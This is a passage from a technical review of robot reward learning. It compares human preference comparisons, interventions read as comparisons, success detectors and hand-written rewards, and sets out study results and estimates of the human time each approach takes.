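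The only baseline on hardware was PEBBLE, which did not use the earlier tasks. The new method ended closer to the target in all four tests. Its average error was about 6 centimetres in the two reaching tests, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 for PEBBLE, and 18.8 and 5.6 centimetres in the two pushing tests, compared with 28.0 and 17.3. But Hejna and Sadigh defined success as ending within 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 for pushing, so the new method's average error exceeded the threshold in every test. The script answered using a distance-based formula, and the hardware results include no policy trained directly on that formula. The trial is therefore evidence about efficient learning from comparisons, but it doesn't test learning from people's answers or show whether comparisons avoid the faults of written rewards.

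People answered comparisons only for simulated tasks. The program chose pairs on which copies of its reward model disagreed, but the two options often looked identical to a person, a problem that scripted answers had hidden. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip such questions and chose more pairs at random. In a simulated reaching task with four users, performance began to decline when a user's answers agreed with the reward formula less than 75% of the time. The same formula also graded the policies, as in other benchmarks of this kind.

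In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used another method to get more out of a small number of human answers. They had a Unitree G1 humanoid pack a box, insert a bottle into a carrier and pass a plate from one hand to the other. One expert compared 100 pairs of recordings, judging progress, clean grasps, smooth motion and safe contact. GPT-5.5, a vision-language model, scored the frames of each recording 12 times, following a written list of milestones and failures. A program then kept one of the 12 sets of scores for each recording, choosing the combination whose totals matched as many of the expert's answers as possible. A smaller model learned to reproduce the selected scores.

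The expert's answers probably constrained the reward only loosely. The 100 pairs contained about 200 recordings, so most recordings appeared in only one comparison. Each recording had 12 sets of scores, so each pair had 144 possible combinations, many of which could match the expert's answer. Much of the reward therefore came from the language model and the written list.

The robot practised for two rounds of 100 attempts per task, and its policy learned to favour stretches of action that scored better than others from similar situations. Success rose from 93% to 100% for the box, from 70% to 98% for the bottle and from 53% to 96% for the plate, with each rate measured over 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues did not run the same practice with success labels or with unselected GPT-5.5 scores, so the results show that the whole process works but not how much the comparisons added. Success rates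 also do not show whether the motion became smoother, as the expert had wanted.

### Interventions as comparisons

An operator who takes over from a robot also makes a comparison, because the takeover implies that the operator's action is better than the one the robot was about to perform. HIL-SERL treats such interventions mainly as extra examples. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, also use the rejected action. They add this term to the policy's ordinary training loss:

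$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a - a_{\text{person}}\rVert - \lVert a - a_{\text{robot}}\rVert\big)$$

Here *a* is the action the policy would choose now, and the other two are the person's action and the robot's rejected one. Suppose the robot was drifting sideways at 4 centimetres per second and the person stopped the drift. If the policy would now drift at 3, it is 3 away from the person's action and 1 away from the rejected one, so the bracket equals 2. If it would drift at 1, the bracket equals −2. Lower values are better, so training moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

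The factor β(*s*), between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the preference in each situation. Training raises it where the person's action has a higher estimated return than the policy's current choice, and pushes it towards 0 where no one intervened. The policy can therefore stop following a person's correction once it has found an equally good action.

Mo and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm, using a success detector as the reward and a few demonstrations to start from. They also tested SILRI, which adds direct imitation of the corrections. The table gives success rates without human help.

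| Task | HIL-SERL | SILRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 16% | 66% | 68% |

The new method clearly did better at pushing the ball but was almost level with SILRI on the other tasks. HIL-SERL had succeeded in every test attempt at the tasks its own developers chose, so its poor results here may partly reflect the tasks and the fixed training settings. The paper does not report how many test attempts each percentage is based on.

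OHP-RL's advantage was larger when corrections were crude. In one test with the sandbag, the operator only moved the arm somewhere safe instead of back towards a useful path. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. A robot that imitates such corrections learns to retreat, whereas one trained on comparisons learns only that retreating was better than what it was doing.

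Preferences could not replace the success reward. When Mo and colleagues removed the reinforcement-learning part of the policy's training on the bell task, success fell from 100% to 34%. The same task gives the clearest sign that preferences affected style. A plot of the arm's paths shows that a policy trained with preferences came down on the bell from above, while one trained without them moved sideways close to it. A sideways approach can knock the bell over, so the difference is partly about success as well as style.

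The moment a person intervenes may also carry information. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a Kinova arm picking up and placing objects. They made two kinds of preference pair from each correction. In one, the corrected motion is preferred to the motion the robot had planned. In the other, each moment before the takeover is preferred to the next, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until the person took over.

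Pairs based on the corrected motion were better for working out where the person wanted the object to go, while those based on timing were better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds compared with 1.18. Combining the two worked well for both, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

One intervention can produce dozens of pairs this way, but the person made only one decision, and the other pairs depend on the researchers' assumption about what led to it. A person might intervene because the robot made a sudden mistake after a good start. Wang and Fitzgerald tried a version in which the robot's behaviour first improves and then deteriorates, but this version predicted interventions less accurately. The study shows that interventions contain usable information about what people want. It doesn't show that a robot would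 behave better after learning from that information, because no robot learned a policy from these preferences.

### The arm trials side by side

None of the trials in the table compares human feedback with a policy trained on a shaped reward on the same hardware.

| Trial | Task | Feedback | Number of labels | Test attempts | Baselines | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torne and colleagues | Table, toast, shorts, cube | Comparisons on named qualities | 1,109 pairs, several judgements each | 20 per task and method | Imitation, copying successes, overall comparisons | Task success |
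| Lin and colleagues | Peeling apples and potatoes | One expert's ratings | 350 strokes, each with an overall score and thickness ratings | 5 per food and method | Imitation, one kind of rating, other training methods | Human score on the training scale |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Reaching, pushing a block | Scripted comparisons | 200 and 2,000, after pre-training | 16 per reaching target, 8 per pushing target | PEBBLE | Measured distance |
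| Chen and colleagues | Box, bottle, plate | One expert's comparisons, used to select a language model's scores | 100 pairs | 100 per task and round | Imitation, copying high-scoring attempts | Task success |
| Mo and colleagues | Bell, ball, sandbag | Interventions read as comparisons, plus success rewards | Not reported | Not reported | HIL-SERL, SILRI and three others | Task success |
| Wang and Fitzgerald | Picking and placing | Interventions read as comparisons | 876 corrections | None, as no policy was trained | Other ways to learn from corrections | Accuracy of predictions |

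## Studies of people who give comparisons or write rewards

In most of the hardware trials, one expert or a few annotators supplied the feedback, and nobody measured how well an engineer could have written a reward for the same task. Researchers who studied how people write rewards found that experts often make mistakes even for very simple tasks, which strengthens the case for learning from comparisons. But a few comparisons can also catch the faults in a written reward, so the finding is also a reason to keep the written reward and test it better.

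### Experts who write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each to write a reward that would teach a simulated creature to feed itself. All of them had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were PhD students. The creature moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The reward had to consist of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

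Participants tried about four rewards on average. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of their final rewards made the right behaviour the best policy, but 53% of the final rewards failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that it was best to be fed and not thirsty, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward was 1 when the creature was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty, and −1 when it was both. The best policy under this reward is to stand by the water and drink forever, even though the reward seems sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away. A lucky trip earns about 3.7 in total, from 0.3 for each of the nine steps there, about 1 for each of ten steps of eating before the creature gets thirsty, and −1 for each of the nine steps back. Staying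 at the water for the same 28 steps would earn at least 5. Most trips go worse, because the creature has a 61% chance of getting thirsty before it reaches the food.

The participant had ranked the states correctly but had not considered how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants ranked states this way, while only 30% mentioned rewards adding up. Someone comparing whole attempts would be less likely to make this mistake, because a creature that starves beside the water looks worse than one that eats.

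The researchers also looked for overfitting, where a reward works well with the algorithm and settings its designer used but badly with others. They tested 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment with 5,196 rewards, changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 almost completely changed which rewards worked best. Rewards for walking robots seem less prone to this problem, since engineers have reused much the same reward on several machines and with more than one algorithm.

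Participants had an hour with a toy problem, which is a hard test for people who would normally have days, and seven of them were undergraduates. But the task was also simpler than real reward design, because they chose only four numbers, while a typical walking reward has fourteen terms. Habit was also part of the problem, since 97% of participants added shaping even though a reward of 1 for every fed step would have been enough for any of the available algorithms. Better advice might prevent many such errors without anyone having to collect comparisons.

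### Comparisons that test a formula

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked whether published rewards agreed with judgements that almost nobody would dispute. They reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the returns for two imagined cases, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the case with the crash a higher return.

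A reward can pass this test and still tolerate far too much risk. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example in which a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Parking correctly beats crashing. But a car that crashes on one trip in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so it also beats a parked car. The reward is indifferent between driving and parking at the success probability *p* where

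$$10p - 50(1-p) = 0$$

which gives *p* = 5/6, or one crash in every six trips.

Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the nine published rewards and converted the results into kilometres per collision. Even the strictest reward allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States, whose crash rate they estimated roughly. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. Leniency can also be justified, because a heavy crash penalty can teach an unskilled policy never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty as the policy improves, much as Seo and colleagues later did for humanoids.

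Using comparisons this way requires no reward model or training. For the smooth walk, one comparison of a recorded walk with a robot standing still would have shown that a weight of 3 on jerkiness was too high.

The 2025 work by Muslimani and colleagues extends this from one pair to many, with a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

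Here *P* is the number of pairs on which the person and the formula agree, and *Q* is the number on which they disagree. *X* is the number that only the formula ties, and *Y* is the number that only the person ties. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. For the drone that flew loops, the annotator and the shaped reward agreed on 561 pairs and disagreed on 363, and the annotator judged the other 76 to be ties. The score is therefore 198 / √(924 × 1,000), or about 0.21. Adding potential-based shaping doesn't change the score if the attempts all have the same distribution of starting states, so an engineer can add such guidance without seeming to change the goal.

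In a first test, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for the hungry creature. Seeing the alignment score raised their rate of picking a reward that trained a good policy by 41%. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a second test, closer to real engineering, in which 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for a simulated lunar lander. One of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of landings, and participants watched 15 of these pairs to learn what this expert wanted. Everyone could see the return their current weights gave each clip, and six of the 11 also saw the alignment score.

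The researchers then trained policies on the final weights. The lander touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the benefit could be much smaller or larger. People with the score reported about 30% less mental workload, but they changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Neither group could train a policy and watch it, which is how engineers usually find mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that a summary of comparisons helps people working from clips and numbers, but it did not compare the summary with ordinary trial and error.

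Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the score directly. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, an answer that contradicts the model by 5 points adds 5.0 to the loss, and a larger gap adds proportionally more. Under the new loss, no answer can add more than 2, so a careless answer distorts the model less. In the driving game Gran Turismo 7, the new loss produced more clearly different driving styles than cross-entropy did.

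### Teaching an arm by comparison

Palan and colleagues had 15 people teach a physical Fetch arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations, steering the arm from a keyboard, and once with DemPref, which used one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. The researchers trained policies in simulation on the two learned rewards and ran each policy three times on the arm.

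Participants rated the DemPref robot higher and said they would rather use that system again, and both differences were statistically significant. The robot that learned only from demonstrations often didn't reach for the target. It had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one of the test scenes the block stood closer to the arm. More varied demonstrations might have prevented this. The reward was a weighted sum of a few features that the researchers had written, such as distance to the target and height above the table, and nobody tried setting those weights by hand.

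Although many users struggled with the keyboard, they did not rate DemPref as significantly easier. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each pair, or more than 11 minutes for 15 comparisons, and several people complained about the delay. One also found it hard to tell what they were being asked to compare in a pair.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to learn rewards from both demonstrations and comparisons. A program that chose comparisons only to halve the remaining possibilities might ask whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles an hour, which no passenger could answer. This method also takes into account how well people can tell the options apart, and it stops asking when the information expected from the next answer is worth less than the person's time. The paper proves that demonstrations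 should come before comparisons, because a demonstration gives a broad idea of the goal and the program can then aim its questions at whatever remains uncertain.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates comparisons by drawing several very different sets of reward weights that fit a person's answers so far and planning the best route under each. It then shows the person the two routes whose comparison would be most informative. It can also change the scene, for example by replacing grass with gravel, to distinguish preferences that would lead to the same route in the original scene. In the user study, 25 people answered six comparisons for a tabletop arm and six for a delivery robot with each of three methods. The table gives median results.

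| | CRED | Random routes in varied scenes | Routes based on the current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with target reward, arm | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Match with target reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Well-chosen questions were both more informative and easier to answer, two aims that can conflict. For the arm, though, the gap in accuracy between CRED and random routes was not statistically significant. Participants compared arrows drawn over simulated scenes, although the researchers later ran the learned rewards on physical robots.

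Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people demonstrating a task attend to some parts of it and neglect others. Someone guiding a robot arm carrying coffee might keep the mug away from a laptop but forget about the person nearby. Their program identifies the neglected feature, discards what the demonstrations implied about it, and chooses comparisons that focus on it. It also tells the demonstrator which feature to look at.

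In one study, 12 people each answered ten comparisons per task about rendered clips of a robot arm. Directing the questions at the missing feature and naming that feature each improved the learned reward, and naming it also reduced workload. These results are a best case, because the researchers told the program which feature was missing instead of having it infer this. Some participants disliked the narrower question, and one preferred to balance the features personally. The simulations suggest that this preference was reasonable. When only one feature was missing, asking about it alone helped at first, but accuracy later fell because the answers didn't show how to weigh that feature against the others.

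Merker and colleagues also compared the effort of answering comparisons with that of physically guiding an arm by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without physical demand, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. The demonstration figures came from 12 other people in an earlier study by the same researchers, so differences between the groups or procedures may have contributed. The results are good evidence that clicking on clips is less tiring than guiding an arm by hand, but weak evidence on whether it takes less thought. Using a keyboard, as in the DemPref study, would also remove much of the physical effort from demonstrations.

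The clips were rendered because running arbitrary motions on a real arm is unsafe without a filter that blocks dangerous ones. With such a filter, people see only clips of acceptable behaviour. According to work that Merker and colleagues cite, a reward model trained on those clips gives too much reward to behaviour that people would reject.

In all three studies, the researchers told participants what the robot should do: stay low over the table, keep away from electronics or hold the mug upright. This makes it possible to measure whether the learned reward is right. But the studies therefore tested how well people can convey a goal that someone else has put into words, which an engineer could have written as a formula. They provide little evidence about preferences that people can't describe.

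### When the goal is a person's comfort

Assistive robots are a better test of such tastes, because only the person being helped can judge what feels right. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) had people rank the ways a physical JACO arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon. Participants also ranked gestures that Blossom, a small social robot, made to express happiness, sadness or anger.

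Dennler and colleagues considered what people experience while they teach a robot. A program that picks questions only for their information keeps showing poor options, since a bad handover can be as informative as a good one, and users see no sign that the robot is learning. An evolutionary search moves towards options that the person has ranked highly, but the options become so similar that they are hard to rank. Dennler and colleagues combined the two methods by choosing the most informative set of options from the region where the search is currently concentrated.

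The first test used 100 simulated users, who each ranked four options 30 times. With eight features to learn, all three methods estimated preferences about equally well, scoring between 0.83 and 0.85 out of 1. But the average quality of the options they showed over the session was about 0 for the information-only method, 0.69 for the evolutionary search and 0.75 for the combination. Real users also found the combined method more intuitive and easier to use. Each handover takes nine seconds, so ranking four takes at least 36 seconds, including the time users spend on bad ones.

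Some goals for powered exoskeletons, which a person wears to assist walking, can be measured. Dennler and colleagues describe earlier work in which an evolutionary search adjusted an exoskeleton's assistance to reduce the energy its wearer used, which amounts to a written reward computed from sensor data. No such sensor exists for comfort or a feeling of stability, and Bıyık and colleagues list exoskeleton gaits among the existing applications of pairwise comparison.

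The wearer can't judge comfort from a video, so simulated clips and paid annotators are no help. Each comparison requires the wearer to walk with both settings and remember how the first one felt. This limits the method to a few dozen questions, and so to tuning a few numbers, similar to the five gait limits that Tucker and colleagues tuned on a two-legged robot. To validate the chosen setting, researchers would have to let the wearer try it again among others without knowing which was which. If the wearer picked it no more often than the others, the earlier answers would have been mostly noise.

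There is also a legal reason to keep the learned part small. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that US regulators treat powered leg exoskeletons for medical use as prescription devices that need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Repeating that work for each wearer's separately trained policy would be very expensive. A manufacturer could more easily validate one controller across a range of settings and use comparisons to choose settings within that range.

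### When people disagree

Most reward models assume that all the answers reflect one set of preferences. If 60 of 100 people prefer a fast handover and 40 prefer a slow one, the Bradley–Terry model fits their pooled answers by giving the fast handover a reward log(60/40), or about 0.41, higher. That difference correctly describes the split, but a policy trained to maximise the reward will always choose the fast handover, which 40 of the people didn't want. Collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't solve this problem.

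Some disagreement disappears when people see the results of their instructions. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020), users without robotics training marked one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid on a map for a robot that carried materials around an industrial site. The program then offered them routes that broke some of these rules but saved time, and learned from their choices how much each rule mattered.

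Nearly all the users accepted some violations of their rules. Within 20 choices, the robot's performance improved by 14% on average, and different users' rules became more alike. Performance improved most for the users whose rules had slowed the robot most. These results were partly inevitable, because relaxing a rule can only shorten the trip and every accepted change moves towards the same fastest route. But users could reject the changes, so the result suggests that they had written stricter rules than they wanted because they couldn't foresee how much the rules would slow the robot. Like the driving audit, this supports writing instructions first and using comparisons to correct them.

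Other differences are matters of taste and will remain. Most people give too few answers to train a separate policy for each person, so Kim and colleagues sort users into a small number of groups and train one policy per group. Each user marks a few clips as good or bad, which is simpler than comparing pairs. The program starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's marks, and retrains each model on its own group. It then repeats the assignment and retraining.

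Suppose a user has marked five clips, and one group's model gives each mark a probability of 0.8 while another's gives each 0.5. The probability of all five marks is then 0.8⁵, or 0.33, under the first model and 0.5⁵, or 0.03, under the second. If the user was equally likely to be in either group beforehand, the probability that they belong to the first is now 91%. Five marks can therefore be enough to place someone in a group, though they are far too few to train a reward model from scratch. To keep a small group's model from overfitting, the program also lets users outside the group influence it slightly.

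When marks were few and noisy, this approach outperformed both a single shared policy and separate policies for each user on three measures of overall welfare. The tests used simulated walking robots and modelled users, so they show that the method can recover groups when groups exist. Trials with people are needed to find out whether real preferences about handovers or gaits fall into a few groups. The manufacturer also has to choose the number of groups, and someone with unusual needs could still get a policy designed for others.

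### Human minutes for one task

No study has timed all the ways of specifying a reward on the same task, but figures from several studies allow a rough estimate. Suppose a robot arm has to set a cup gently on a shelf, each attempt takes 10 seconds, and resetting the scene takes another 20. The middle columns separate what researchers measured on other tasks from the assumptions made here.

| Approach | Measured elsewhere | Assumed for the cup | Human minutes |
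|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward, training in simulation | 60-minute session, about four rewards tried | The same hour is enough; ten attempts on the arm as a final check | 65 |
| Written reward, training on the arm | 60-minute session, about four rewards tried | One hour of supervised practice for each reward | 300 |
| Success detector | 5 minutes of images, 20–30 demonstrations, 60–150 minutes of practice | 30 seconds per demonstration; someone watches all the practice | 75–170 |
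| Demonstrations alone | 50 to 200 demonstrations | 30 seconds each | 25–100 |
| Comparisons, with a neural reward model | 295 pairs | 15 seconds per pair; 150 recorded attempts; 50 demonstrations to start from | 175 |
| Comparisons that set the weights of written features | About 30 minutes in total | An engineer has already written the features | 30 |

The hour for a written reward is the session length in Booth and colleagues' experiment, and the 30 minutes in the last row is the time Palan and colleagues report for the reaching task. The data for the success detector and for demonstrations come from HIL-SERL and its imitation baselines, and the 295 pairs come from Torne and colleagues' toast task. Fifteen seconds per pair is much longer than the three to five seconds people needed in the 2017 study, because here they watch whole attempts instead of short clips.

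Judging takes about 74 of the 175 minutes in the fifth row, and producing the attempts to judge takes the rest. If the robot already works all day and records its attempts, most of that remaining time is saved. A simulator similarly saves time with a written reward, where the difference between 65 and 300 minutes is almost entirely time spent supervising practice on the arm.

The methods also differ in their results and in who can use them. The demonstrations that take the least time may produce an unreliable robot, as they did in the Jenga task, and a success detector that looks only at the final image can't teach the arm to be gentle. A written reward can include gentleness if the wrist has a force sensor. Anyone who has handled a cup can answer the comparisons, but writing a reward takes an hour of an engineer's time, and more than half of the people who spent that hour in the grid experiment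 ended up with a faulty reward.

The ranking would change again for a second object. A penalty on impact force would probably need little change to work for a plate, whereas HIL-SERL needs new images and demonstrations for every task. It is hard to predict whether a reward model trained on cups would recognise a gently placed plate, and finding out would take at least a few dozen new comparisons.
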